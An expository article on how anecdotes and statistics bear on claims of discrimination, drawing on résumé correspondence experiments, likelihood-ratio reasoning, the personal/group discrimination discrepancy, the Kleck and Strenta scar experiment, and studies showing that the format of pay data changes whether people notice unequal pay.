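# Anecdotes and statistics in judging claims of discrimination

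## Claims about group treatment and the evidence for them

Discrimination means putting people at a disadvantage relative to others because they belong to a social group, such as one defined by race, sex, religion or age. This is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. Because it requires a comparison with others, a bar owner who insults every customer alike behaves badly but does not discriminate.

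People argue about discrimination using anecdotes and statistics. An anecdote reports one or a few cases that were not selected in a way that would make them representative. Statistics describe groups, for example by giving the share of women among a firm's managers or the average pay of Black and White workers. Either can be accurate and still not support the conclusion someone draws from it. Such mistakes can make discrimination look more common than it is, or hide it.

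Three everyday arguments about discrimination each start from something the speaker may know well and move, or invite the listener to move, to a different kind of claim. One person says, "I was turned down because of my sex." Another says, "I have never experienced racism, so it must be rare." A third says that a woman runs the company, so women are not held back there. Judging these arguments requires separating four kinds of claim.

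| Claim | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it happens | One well-documented case | A search so thorough that a case would have turned up, and none did |
| Single cause: it happened to me | Signs that the same decision-maker would have treated me better had I belonged to another group: a remark, a written rule, a similar applicant who fared better | Similar people from other groups who fared just as badly, or a reason that would have settled the matter anyway |
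| Rate: it happens this often | A count of cases set against a count of the occasions on which it could have happened, from a representative sample | The same sort of count with a different result |
| Cause: it explains the gap between groups | A comparison that varies group membership and nothing else, with an estimate of how much of the gap follows | A gap of the same size where decision-makers cannot see the group, or other differences that account for it |

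Some individual cases of discrimination are beyond dispute. In 2002 a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men, and an employee explained the refusal by pointing to a sign that said the bar did not serve Roma. This establishes why the men were refused, and it disproves the claim that Romanian bars never turn Roma away. Disproving the claim that they rarely do would require a count of how often it happens. In hiring, for example, if one in every thousand of five million decisions were an unfair refusal, there would be 5,000 genuine cases, enough for years of news stories, yet unfair refusals would still be rare.

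A man or woman who blames a rejection on sex is making a single-cause claim. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, mentions a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, brought in 2019 against a chain of adult shops. Employees at two branches had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for its sales jobs. Few rejected applicants have such evidence, because they see their own rejection but not the other applications.

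Someone who concludes that racism is rare because they have never experienced it is generalizing from one person's experience. The sample is small, the speaker may not belong to the group at risk, and much unequal treatment goes unnoticed. For example, an applicant who gets no reply can't tell from the silence whether the employer skipped the résumé because of a name or because it was weak. A woman who heads a company does refute the claim that no woman can rise to the top there. But having a woman or a man in the top job doesn't show whether the company holds women back. That requires comparing the share of eligible women who rose with the share of similar men who did.

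### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

An unequal outcome between groups, such as a gap in jobs or pay, may come from unequal treatment or from something else. When Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) wrote *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, official figures showed that Black Americans were twice as likely as White Americans to be unemployed and earned nearly 25% less when they had work. People disagreed about employers' part in this. Some blamed prejudice, others blamed differences in skill, and some thought affirmative action had led employers to favour Black applicants. Surveys could not settle the disagreement because employers know far more about an applicant than a survey records, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer.

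Equal outcomes do not prove equal treatment. If half of all employers favour men and the other half favour women by the same margin, the average gap is zero, but applicants of both sexes still lose jobs because of their sex.

US law has a term for each side of this distinction. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex; the shops that allegedly would not consider men are an example. Disparate impact, usually called indirect discrimination outside the United States, occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than another without adequate justification. Also in 2019, the EEOC sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that everyone had to take, alleging that it had a disparate impact on women.

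### Rates, chance and the weight of evidence

A rate is the number of cases with an outcome divided by the number that could have had it, which is called the denominator. If a firm receives applications from 100 women and 100 men and calls back 6 of the women and 10 of the men, the denominator is 100 for each sex. The callback rate, the share of applications that get a positive reply from the employer, is 6% for women and 10% for men. A report that the firm rejected 94 women, given without the denominator, would be true but would sound damning to readers who didn't know that the firm also rejected 90 men.

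Even if the firm treats women no worse than men, and in the long run calls back 10% of each, the number of callbacks would vary from one batch of 100 women to the next. About three batches in four would bring between 7 and 13 callbacks, and about 12 in 100 would bring 6 or fewer. This chance difference between a sample's rate and the true rate is called sampling error, and it tends to shrink as the sample grows. When the true rate is 10%, its typical size is 3 percentage points with 100 applications and 0.6 points with 2,500.

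Six callbacks in 100 applications are weak evidence about the firm's true callback rate for women. The likelihood ratio measures how weak. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Exactly six callbacks have a probability of about 16% if the true rate is 6.5% and about 6% if it is 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.7, which only weakly favors the lower rate. With 60 callbacks in 1,000 applications, the same proportion, the ratio exceeds 20,000.

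Even a ratio that large doesn't show what caused the rate. The women may have had less experience than the men or applied for more sought-after posts, and no amount of the same data would rule that out.

### Experiments with fictitious applicants

Researchers can address this difficulty with a correspondence experiment, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ, on average, only in a signal of group membership. The signal is usually a name for ethnicity, and a date of birth or career length for age, as IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* explains. Researchers now use the method with landlords as well as employers, and *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (2026) pools such experiments from around the world on five grounds of discrimination, including disability and social origin.

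Bertrand and Mullainathan ran what remains the best-known résumé experiment. They took real résumés from job websites, changed the schools and past employers, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker set before adding names. They chose first names that were far more common in one race than the other on the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but didn't sound that way to many people. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. They randomly chose which résumé in each pair got the Black-sounding name, then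 counted the employers' messages.

Assigning the names at random separates employers' treatment of applicants from differences in qualifications. The same résumé went out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's, so experience, schooling and everything else on the page balanced out across the two groups of names. The applicants existed only on paper, so employers could not be reacting to qualities the researchers had failed to record. Critics of earlier experiments, which sent trained pairs of actors to interviews, objected that no two actors are alike and that actors who know a study's purpose may unintentionally produce the result they expect.

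Résumés with White-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, and résumés with Black-sounding names 6.45%. That is about one callback for every 10 applications with a White-sounding name and one for every 15 with a Black-sounding name. With close to 5,000 résumés, the gap of 3.2 points is about four times its typical sampling error. These figures, rounded to 10% and 6.5%, can illustrate most of the mistakes people make with cases and figures.

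The gap can be correctly described as 3.2 percentage points, a 50% advantage for White-sounding names, or a one-third penalty for Black-sounding ones, so a speaker can choose a larger or smaller number.

When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because 83% of all employers called nobody. Some 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. Part of each figure is due to chance, because an employer with no preference who receives four résumés will sometimes call one applicant and not another who is just as good. The figures are therefore not the shares of employers who discriminate against each group. But chance favours neither group, and the gap between 8.4% and 3.5% is far too large for chance to explain.

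*The Discrimination Paradox*, an essay in Unsafe Science, a newsletter more often critical of research on bias, suggests that discrimination can be rare and still produce a large gap between groups. In its example, 500 Black and 500 White applicants with equivalent records receive 236 callbacks in total. Equal treatment would give each group 118. If employers instead call 136 White and 100 Black applicants, the White group gets 36% more callbacks, though this takes only 18 unfair decisions, or 1.8% of the 1,000 applicants.

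The arithmetic is right, but the 1.8% is small largely because its denominator includes every White applicant and every applicant whom no employer would have called anyway. The 18 lost callbacks are 3.6% of the 500 Black applicants, and 15% of the 118 Black applicants who would have heard back under equal treatment. Someone who says that discrimination hardly ever happens and someone who says that it greatly harms Black applicants may be describing the same 18 decisions.

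### Larger experiments on race and sex

Experiments beyond the two cities studied in 2004 support that result. In 2017 the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and colleagues pooled 24 US experiments on race, with more than 55,000 applications. They found that White applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, and that the gap had not narrowed since 1989.

Later experiments are larger, and their proportional gaps are smaller. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a 9% advantage for White names. Much of the difference between this figure and the 50% found in 2001 and 2002 arises because the later employers contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants,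 so a gap of about two points is a much smaller percentage of the callback rate. Two other recent US experiments that Kline and colleagues cite found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, which were 23% and 17% of the Black callback rate. Very large firms may also discriminate less than small ones. The 2001–2002 experiment and the 2019–2021 experiment differ in too many ways to be used to measure a trend.

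Firms also vary widely around this average. The 20% of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) had already concluded from earlier experiments that discrimination is slight in most jobs and heavy in a few.

*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment on the hiring of new college graduates, in which 36,880 applications were sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. White men's callback rate was about 15%. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women, while the rate for Hispanic women did not differ significantly from that of White men. In management jobs, the gap for Black men widened to 5.1 points, and White women's callback rate was 18% lower than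 White men's.

Kline and colleagues found that men and women were, on average, about equally likely to hear back. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with the differences spread roughly symmetrically around zero. Clothing shops tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Among the same applications, those whose graduation dates implied an age above 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to get a response, and membership of an LGBTQ club made no significant difference.

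Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US experiments with 243,202 applications. Men's callback rate was about 5% below women's, with a margin of error from 10% below to 1% above, so the data are compatible with no average difference. Female applicants did better relative to male ones in occupations that employed more women. The gap was largest in nursing, where men got roughly half the callbacks that women got. The estimates for engineering and law favored men but were based on few applications, and in every occupation where the estimate favored men, the margin of error included zero. The case for a male advantage in male-dominated work therefore depends on the trend across occupations, not on any one of them. The advantage for women in female-dominated jobs appeared among White applicants but not Black ones, although Park and Oh warn that the Black samples are too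 small for firm conclusions.

### What callbacks leave out

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not calculate a difference in hiring or earnings from the gap they found in callbacks, and nobody can do so from callbacks alone. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that the callback gap overstates the gap in jobs, because a lost interview deprives an applicant of a job only if it would have led to an offer. They also cite a study that found larger gaps at the offer stage than at the callback stage.

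The large US experiments on race also cover a narrow range of jobs, mostly entry-level posts that accept applications from strangers. They leave out senior appointments, promotions and jobs that people find through friends, and the graduate experiment also left out most positions in medicine, law, engineering and accounting. Names are an imperfect signal of race, because some employers will not notice them and many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. The penalty measured for a name like Lakisha may therefore differ from the penalty an average Black applicant faces.

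Real applicants also choose where to apply. Researchers send fictitious applications wherever there is a suitable vacancy, but a person who knows or suspects which employers are hostile can avoid them. That person would then face a smaller gap than the experiment measured, but would have fewer employers to choose from.

Finally, the method detects disparate treatment but mostly misses disparate impact. If a company requires a lifting test or a diploma that fewer members of one group can pass or have, the study won't show that unequal effect, because the researchers give both fictitious applicants the same qualifications.

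## What one person's experience can show

Suppose a woman sends out 20 job applications, hears nothing, and suspects that employers are passing her over because of her name. To judge how strong this evidence is, she can compare her record with the callback rates in the résumé experiment of 2001 and 2002, which were about 10% for the favoured names and 6.5% for the disfavoured ones, and see which rate fits better.

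The chance of hearing nothing from 20 applications is the chance of hearing nothing from one, raised to the 20th power. At a callback rate of 6.5% that is 0.935^20, or 26%. At 10% it is 0.90^20, or 12%. The likelihood ratio is 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2. If she thought beforehand that the two rates were equally likely, she should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. That is a reason for suspicion, but about one in eight favoured applicants would also hear nothing.

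Other records tell her no more:

| Callbacks from 20 applications | Chance at 6.5% | Chance at 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 12% | 2.1 |
| One | 36% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Two | 24% | 29% | 0.8 |
| Three or more | 14% | 32% | 0.4 |

A ratio below 1 favours the higher callback rate, so three or more callbacks would point mildly towards equal treatment, although about one in seven disfavoured applicants gets that many.

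She might instead compare results with a friend who has a favoured name, an equally good résumé and 20 applications of her own. On average the friend gets 2 callbacks and the disfavoured applicant gets 1.3, but the applicant still gets more than her friend about 24% of the time. The friend gets none 12% of the time, and the applicant then has a 74% chance of at least one, so this happens in 9% of comparisons. The friend gets exactly one 27% of the time, and the applicant then has a 38% chance of two or more, which adds 10%. In about another 5%, the friend gets two or more and the applicant gets more still. The two tie 22% of the time, so the applicant does at least as well as her friend in 46% of comparisons.

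The friend gets more callbacks in the other 54% of cases. But if employers called both women back at the same 10% rate, the friend would still get more callbacks 39% of the time. A friend's getting more callbacks therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 as evidence of discrimination.

How many applications would tell the two rates apart reliably? By the usual standard, a real gap of this size should produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time (80% power), and a gap of zero should do so only 5% of the time (the 5% level). The number needed in each group is approximately

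(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.065 × 0.935) / (0.10 − 0.065)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap between them. The result is 7.85 × 0.151 / 0.001225, or about 965 applications per group. At 20 applications a month, each woman would need about four years to send that many.

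A series of applications with no replies at all would be informative sooner. Each unanswered application multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.935 / 0.90, or about 1.04, so it takes 79 in a row to reach a ratio of 20. Only about one disfavoured applicant in 200 would get no reply to any of her first 79 applications.

### Why more experience does not settle it

These calculations assume the woman knows how fair employers would respond to her résumé. She usually doesn't, and sending more applications would not help her determine whether discrimination or a weaker résumé explains a rate of 6.5%.

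If she overrates her résumé, she will also overestimate the evidence of discrimination. Suppose she believes that fair employers would call her back 15% of the time and that discrimination would cut this by a third, to 10%. Twenty applications without a callback then give a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of discrimination, up from 2 with an accurate estimate. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019), a theoretical paper by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, models this mechanism more generally. In the model, an overconfident person gets less recognition than he thinks he deserves and explains the gap by overestimating discrimination against the groups he belongs to and underestimating discrimination against the groups he competes with.

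The model implies that members of a group will see more discrimination against it than outsiders do, and surveys are consistent with this. In a German survey of people aged 39 to 50, 69% of women and 43% of men thought that much remained to be done for equality between the sexes. But the same gap would appear if women knew more about how employers treat women, so it doesn't show that overconfidence causes it.

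The applicant lacks a comparison. Kleck and Strenta (1980), in *Perceptions of the Impact of Negatively Valued Physical Characteristics on Social Interaction*, point out that people ordinarily work out causes by noticing what changes along with an effect. Someone with a missing arm can't remove the disability to see whether strangers become friendlier. Because the disability is present at every encounter, it is a possible cause of everything that happens there. The person can still compare how different people behave, and marked differences would suggest that the disability is not the cause.

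Researchers can sometimes find the comparison that the individual lacks. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) tests for bias in police searches by comparing how the same driver is treated when officers perceive the driver as Hispanic and when they perceive the driver as white. The driver's fixed characteristics cancel out, but researchers still have to allow for anything that changed between stops and affected both the officer's perception and the decision to search. The test also needs many drivers, because one person's few stops, like one person's 20 applications, are too few to be informative.

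A person's experience isn't a random sample, however long they have lived. Someone who has spent 20 years at one firm knows a great deal about that firm, which may discriminate much more or much less than most. Friends' experiences add less information than their number suggests, because friends often share a trade, a town and a social circle. People who avoid employers they expect to be hostile will also have fewer bad experiences to report.

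Two honest people can give opposite accounts of how employers treat men. Men get far fewer callbacks than women for nursing jobs, so a man who applied for those jobs might disagree with a man who applied for office jobs, and each could be right about the jobs he applied for.

### Ambiguous incidents at work

In psychology, attributional ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a bad outcome reflects something about oneself or prejudice against one's group. The term comes from work by Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major. A rejected applicant faces this uncertainty, as does an employee whose manager interrupts her.

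For *Was It Me or Was It Gender Discrimination?*, Doering, Doering and Tilcsik (2023) interviewed 31 professional women in the United States about such incidents. One of them, Kelly, was a product manager at a security company that promoted a male colleague over her. He had more experience in the industry, but she thought she performed better and said he had been on and off a performance improvement plan. Her supervisor never clearly explained what she would have to do to be promoted. Four years later, she still couldn't work out why she had been passed over.

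Kelly had more evidence than most rejected applicants, because she knew the man who was promoted and something of his work, but she could not see how her supervisor weighed experience against performance. Even a well-informed colleague could not detect some kinds of discrimination. For example, a manager might always promote the clearly better candidate and prefer men only when two candidates are about equal. He could defend each decision, and only a long series of close ones would reveal the pattern.

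Doering and her co-authors surveyed 600 professional women through the online platform Prolific. For 2019, 74.2% reported at least one incident that might have been sex discrimination but that they were unsure about, and 64.2% reported at least one that they were sure about. The difference was larger for frequent experiences: 22.8% had ambiguous incidents often or very often, compared with 10.5% for obvious ones. The sample was not random, so these percentages are not estimates for all professional women. The percentages also don't measure the rate of discrimination, because, as the researchers stress, an unknown fraction of ambiguous incidents result from bias and the rest from misunderstanding.

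In a further experiment, they asked women how they would respond to an incident that was either obviously or ambiguously discriminatory. The women expected to tell a supervisor or the personnel department about an obvious incident, but to respond to an ambiguous one by working harder or presenting themselves differently. If women act as they predict, they will report few of the ambiguous incidents, and an employer who counts complaints will undercount the discrimination among them.

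Whether people see ambiguous treatment as discrimination depends partly on who they are. *Perceiving Discrimination on the Job*, which analyses survey data from several US cities, finds that Black, Hispanic and female workers were more likely than others to perceive race discrimination at work, after allowing for differences in their jobs and workplaces. Workers who had authority over others, had been promoted, belonged to a union or had more education were also more likely to perceive it. The researchers suggest that such workers feel entitled to more or know more about their legal rights. If so, two people who receive the same treatment may report it differently, and surveys of personal experience reflect both how people are treated and how readily they call it discrimination.

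About a third of Black workers, and a quarter each of Latino and Asian American workers, reported unfair treatment in their current job in 2022 because of race or ethnicity. These figures come from *Work Trends*, published by the Heldrich Center, a workforce research centre at Rutgers University. In the centre's *A Workplace Divided* (2023), one in ten Black workers and one in ten White workers reported unfair treatment because of their sex, gender identity or age. Such reports are too common to ignore, but they are based on workers' perceptions.

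Whether people perceive discrimination does depend on the circumstances, however. In *Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (2022), the economist Hannah Ruebeck describes a registered experiment in which online workers took a quiz and then got either a harder, better-paid proofreading task or an easier, worse-paid one. Some workers learned that a manager who knew their race and sex had assigned the task, others that a manager who didn't know these had assigned it, and others that an algorithm had assigned it using only quiz scores and education. Those who got the easier task then wrote down what would have had to be different about them to get the harder one. Ruebeck counted an answer as perceived discrimination if it mentioned race, gender, bias or discrimination.

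Ruebeck (2026) reports in *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592 and AEARCTR-0011806)* that, in this experiment and a second one, fewer than 1% of workers gave such an answer when the decision-maker could not see their race or sex and they had not learned who got the harder task before. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, she had used the first experiment's results to predict rates of 20% to 40% in three other conditions of the second. The workers were responding, at least in part, to whether discrimination was possible. Real applicants seldom learn that much about how an employer decided.

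### Seeing discrimination against the group but not oneself

Members of disadvantaged groups usually report less discrimination against themselves than against their group, a pattern psychologists call the personal/group discrimination discrepancy. The psychologist Faye Crosby described it in *The Denial of Personal Discrimination* (1984), which draws on her survey of working women in the Boston area. The women knew that women in general did not get the rewards they deserved at work, but most thought they had escaped sex discrimination themselves. Crosby concluded that these women were mistaken. Porter (1991) observes in *The Personal/Group Discrimination Discrepancy* that if the women discriminated against are always other women, it is hard to say who they are.

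One objection was that Crosby's respondents might simply have been lucky. In 1990, Taylor, Wright, Moghaddam and Richard Lalonde therefore surveyed Haitian and Indian women living in Montreal, who were likely to have met discrimination on several grounds. They asked each woman, in four separate questions, whether she had faced discrimination because of her race, her culture, her status as a newcomer to Canada and her sex, then asked the same questions about Haitians or Indians in general. Unlike the women in Crosby's survey, these women reported substantial discrimination against themselves, but they gave their group higher ratings on all four grounds. According to Porter, researchers have since found the same pattern among Jewish Montrealers, Black Americans in Miami and Inuit in Arctic Quebec.

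Crosby attributes the discrepancy to denial. Admitting that one has personally faced discrimination means blaming a particular person, who may retaliate, and a woman who thinks of herself as untypical may not connect her treatment with her sex. Porter's experiments with women are evidence against this last idea. She expected women who identified more closely with women as a group to show a smaller discrepancy, but they showed a larger one.

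The psychologists Mauricio Carvallo and Brett Pelham, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, offer better evidence for a motive. They propose that people overlook unfair treatment by those whose acceptance they want. Among college students, the discrepancy was almost twice as large for those with a strong need to belong as for those with a weak one. In another experiment, a man called Chris, whom the researchers had described as holding very traditional views about women, criticized female students' work. Women who believed he was single blamed their own work, while those who believed he was married and expecting a child thought he had judged them unfairly. In a third experiment, the discrepancy disappeared when students first solved a word puzzle full of terms such as "welcomed" and "included". These experiments show that motives can change what people report, but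 not which group of women judged Chris correctly.

The error might also be in people's estimates of discrimination against their group. Taylor and his co-authors considered that people may exaggerate it, and Porter lists reasons why they might. A high estimate strengthens the group's claim to resources, makes a member's success look more impressive, and gives members an excuse for failure. She notes that researchers had neglected the possibility of exaggeration, probably because it was unpopular.

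Another possibility is that people judge themselves and their group against different standards. A woman might compare her own treatment with that of other women she knows, and women's treatment with men's. *Comparative processes in personal and group judgments* (1999) reports that high- and low-status groups both show the discrepancy, and that people also see more privilege in their group than in their own lives. A reluctance to face painful facts therefore can't be the whole explanation.

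Both reports may be accurate, because many small personal risks add up to a large total for the group. In the running example, suppose that each time a disfavoured applicant applies, there is a 3.5% chance that the employer withholds a callback a favoured applicant would have received. Over 20 applications, the chance of losing no callbacks this way is 0.965^20, or 49%. About half of the disfavoured applicants would therefore lose no callbacks to discrimination, but a group of 1,000 disfavoured applicants would still lose about 700 in total. Someone who says "employers discriminate against us, but not against me" may be right, though none of the applicants could tell which half she was in.

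This arithmetic fits questions like Taylor's, which ask whether people in a group face discrimination "in general". It fits less well when researchers ask about the average member, as Carvallo and Pelham did. If everyone correctly judged both their own experience and the average member's on the same scale, the two sets of answers would have the same average. The discrepancy points to an error in this case, but it does not show whether the personal or the group figure is wrong.

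### The scar experiment

Kleck and Strenta's experiment is the best-known evidence that people can see discrimination that isn't there. They randomly assigned 24 female college students to three groups of eight. Each student expected to talk to another woman who believed the student had a mild allergy, mild epilepsy or a facial scar, depending on her group. The experimenter painted the scar on with theatrical make-up, let the student see it in a mirror, and then secretly wiped it off while applying what he said was moisturizer. The other woman worked for the researchers but didn't know the purpose of the study, and she wasn't told about the supposed allergy or epilepsy.

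The pair talked for about six minutes about how people make friends. The students then rated the other woman's behaviour on 14-point scales. On average, they rated her tension at 2.4 in the allergy group, 7.1 in the epilepsy group and 8.0 in the scar group. While watching a recording of her, the students in the epilepsy and scar groups also pointed out more behaviour that they took to be a reaction to their condition. The scar group often mentioned where she looked.

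The students may have been trying to give the researchers the result they seemed to want. To test this, Kleck and Strenta ran a further experiment with 30 women, in which one of two allergy groups read that the other person's behaviour would probably differ. Judges rated how much effect each woman's comments attributed to her condition, and the averages were 2.2 for the ordinary allergy group, 2.5 for the allergy group that had received the hint, and 5.0 for the epilepsy group. The women's own expectations about a condition mattered more than the researchers' apparent expectations. But this time the women's ratings of the other person's behaviour, including her tenseness, did not differ significantly between the groups.

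A student who expected a reaction might also have behaved awkwardly and so provoked a real one. Outside observers who watched the recordings couldn't tell which condition the student had been in, which suggests that the difference lay in the students' perceptions. But the observers agreed poorly with one another, so they might have missed subtle differences. *Physical Disability and the Perception of Social Interaction* (Strenta and Kleck, 1984) reported that people who believed a woman on a recording was talking to someone with a scar broke her behaviour into finer pieces and paid more attention to her non-verbal signals.

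The experiment is small, and popular accounts make it sound larger. The Daily Economy's *What a 1980s Facial-Scar Experiment Shows About How We See Discrimination* describes dozens of volunteers who pretended to have a condition, "often a facial scar". Only eight of the 54 women who took part in a conversation believed they had a scar, and they were not pretending. The researchers repeated the epilepsy and allergy conditions but not the scar. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1980s*, a list of 83 studies in an atlas of replications, doesn't include the experiment, though the atlas may not have recorded every replication.

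Kleck and Strenta themselves called generalizing their results to people with lasting disabilities "tenuous at best". Their participants believed in their condition for only minutes, during a meeting with one stranger. A person who has lived with a scar for years may have learned to tell a reaction to it from ordinary awkwardness. The researchers also told every student that they were interested in whether the stranger would react, which doesn't happen in ordinary life. Most importantly, the experiment contained no real discrimination to detect, so it shows that expectation can produce a false report, but not what proportion of reports in everyday life are false or how often people miss discrimination.

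### "It never happened to me" and "it happens to me all the time"

"It never happened to me" is good evidence against the claim that everyone in the speaker's group meets open hostility, but weaker evidence about how often such hostility occurs. Suppose someone has been in 20 situations where open discrimination could have occurred, would have noticed it each time, and saw none. If the true rate in those situations were 14%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Their experience is therefore strong evidence only against rates above roughly one in seven. When discrimination leaves no sign, not having noticed any is almost no evidence that it didn't happen. This applies equally to a man who has never noticed discrimination against men and a Black woman who has never noticed racism.

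"It happens to me all the time" can be strong evidence, because several weak signs together can be strong evidence if they are independent. If five independent incidents are each twice as likely under discrimination as without it, together they are 32 times as likely (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). But the incidents are independent only if no other single explanation could account for them all. Alicia, a Filipina whom Doering and colleagues interviewed, proposed an idea at a meeting and got almost no response, and a man who later made the same point was well received. She first thought she had spoken too quietly. After similar experiences throughout her career, she attributed the response to her sex, race and age. If a quiet manner had caused the first incident, it could have caused the later ones too, so the number of incidents alone would not be evidence against that explanation. The pattern would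 be stronger evidence of discrimination if colleagues also ignored her when she spoke loudly, or listened to equally quiet men.

Someone who reports constant mistreatment may also be right. If some employers discriminate heavily and most hardly at all, a person who works for one that does will face discrimination repeatedly, while others in the same group seldom will. Her account can then be excellent evidence about that employer, particularly if she has seen how the same manager treats similar colleagues from another group. It is weak evidence about employers in general because it covers only one workplace.

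## How the form of the evidence changes what people see

An employee who knows one workplace well may still lack the figures that would show whether it discriminates. Even with the figures, people judge the same facts differently when they see them as separate cases, as a table or as a story. They overlook unequal pay in records they have just read, and they also see discrimination in hiring decisions that treated everyone alike.

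### Pay gaps that people miss one department at a time

Faye Crosby attributed women's reluctance to see discrimination against themselves to denial, but she also studied how the presentation of pay data affects what people notice. In 1986 she and three colleagues published *Cognitive biases in the perception of discrimination: The importance of format*. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes the design of several such studies. Students read about an imaginary company with sex discrimination in all ten of its departments. Half received the data on sex, performance and salary in one large table, and half received the same data one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination.

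A pattern of unequal pay can be harder to notice when readers see departments one at a time. Suppose that pay differences between similar men and women arose by chance and were equally likely to favour either sex. Women would be paid less in any one department half the time, so a reader who judges each department separately has little reason to object. Women would be paid less in all of ten departments only about once in 1,024 times. A reader who sees the departments in sequence has to remember the earlier ones to notice that women are paid less in all of them.

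Some patterns of discrimination are also harder to see than others. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), Rutte and colleagues gave people the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company that underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. Participants easily detected ordinal inequity, in which the better-qualified sex earns less within a department. They had more trouble when the better-qualified sex earned more in each department but the company still underpaid one sex for its qualifications.

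Suppose fair pay at a company is $30,000 plus $1,000 for each point of a qualification score, but the company pays every woman $4,000 less.

| Department | Women's score | Men's score | Women's pay | Men's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| B | 6 | 8 | $32,000 | $38,000 |
| C | 11 | 6 | $37,000 | $36,000 |

Only department A looks wrong at first glance. In B the better-qualified men earn more, and in C the better-qualified women earn more. Both seem right until the reader compares departments to work out what a point is worth. The men in A and B differ by two points and $2,000, so a point is worth $1,000. At that rate, the $6,000 gap in B is three times what the scores justify, and the women in C should earn $5,000 more than the men instead of $1,000 more.

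Combining departments can make the problem visible. If B and C each employ as many women as men, the women in the two departments together average 8.5 points and $34,500, while the men average 7 points and $37,000. Neither department shows ordinal inequity, but their average does. (Averages can mislead too, if women and men cluster in different departments.)

Participants in the 1994 experiment judged the discrimination more unfair when the company underpaid women than when it underpaid men. Some may have been slower to notice the underpayment of men, while others may have noticed it just as readily but thought it less serious, perhaps because they believed that women face more unfairness elsewhere. A fairness rating can't distinguish between these explanations.

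Rutte and Messick (1996), in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, again used ten departments and found that the amount of information, its format and the sex of the person judging all influenced how fair the salaries seemed. They suggest that people may make errors in taking in the figures or in explaining them. Heineck and Deutsch (2024), in *Beyond the incident*, ran six experiments on repeated discrimination and found that people perceived more discrimination when the victims had little control, but this effect was significant only when the cases appeared in a table rather than in sequence.

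All of these experiments deal directly with discrimination, but the cases are imaginary. Real employees are usually more like the students who saw one department at a time, because they learn what colleagues earn piece by piece, if at all.

### Seeing the hired or the rejected

The public can often count the people a firm has hired but seldom the people it has turned away. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, tested whether judgments of discrimination depend on which group people see. In one of their ten experiments, a nationally representative sample of 448 Americans read about a private school recruiting teachers. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as qualified as the men, and the principal hired half of all applicants. Some participants learned that 20% of the people hired were women, and others that 20% of the people rejected were women.

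Each of these facts implies the other, and together they mean that the principal hired women and men at the same rate. Participants rated the principal on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no discrimination, higher numbers meant discrimination against women, and lower numbers meant discrimination against men. Those who saw the hired teachers gave an average rating of 5.64, and those who saw the rejected applicants gave 4.53. The same fair principal therefore seemed slightly biased against women or slightly biased against men, depending on which list participants saw.

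Hsee and Li attribute this to people neglecting the part of the outcome they have not seen and expecting the part they have seen to be split evenly between men and women. They asked a separate sample for the ideal share of women among the teachers hired or among those rejected. The median answer was 50% in both cases, although only 20% of the applicants were women.

The two habits predict how large the effect should be. Let A be the minority's share of the accepted candidates and R its share of the rejected ones. People who see the accepted candidates judge discrimination against the minority by how far A falls below 50%, and people who see the rejected ones judge it by how far R rises above 50%. The difference between these judgements is

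(50% − A) − (R − 50%) = 100% − (A + R)

If the decision-maker accepts half of the candidates, the minority's shares of the accepted (A) and the rejected (R) average to its share of the whole pool (C), so the difference is 100% − 2C. That is 60 percentage points when the pool is 20% female and zero when it is half female. An experiment with applicants to a committee fit the prediction. Ratings from people who saw the accepted applicants and people who saw the rejected ones differed by two points when 30% of the applicants were Republicans, and hardly at all when half were.

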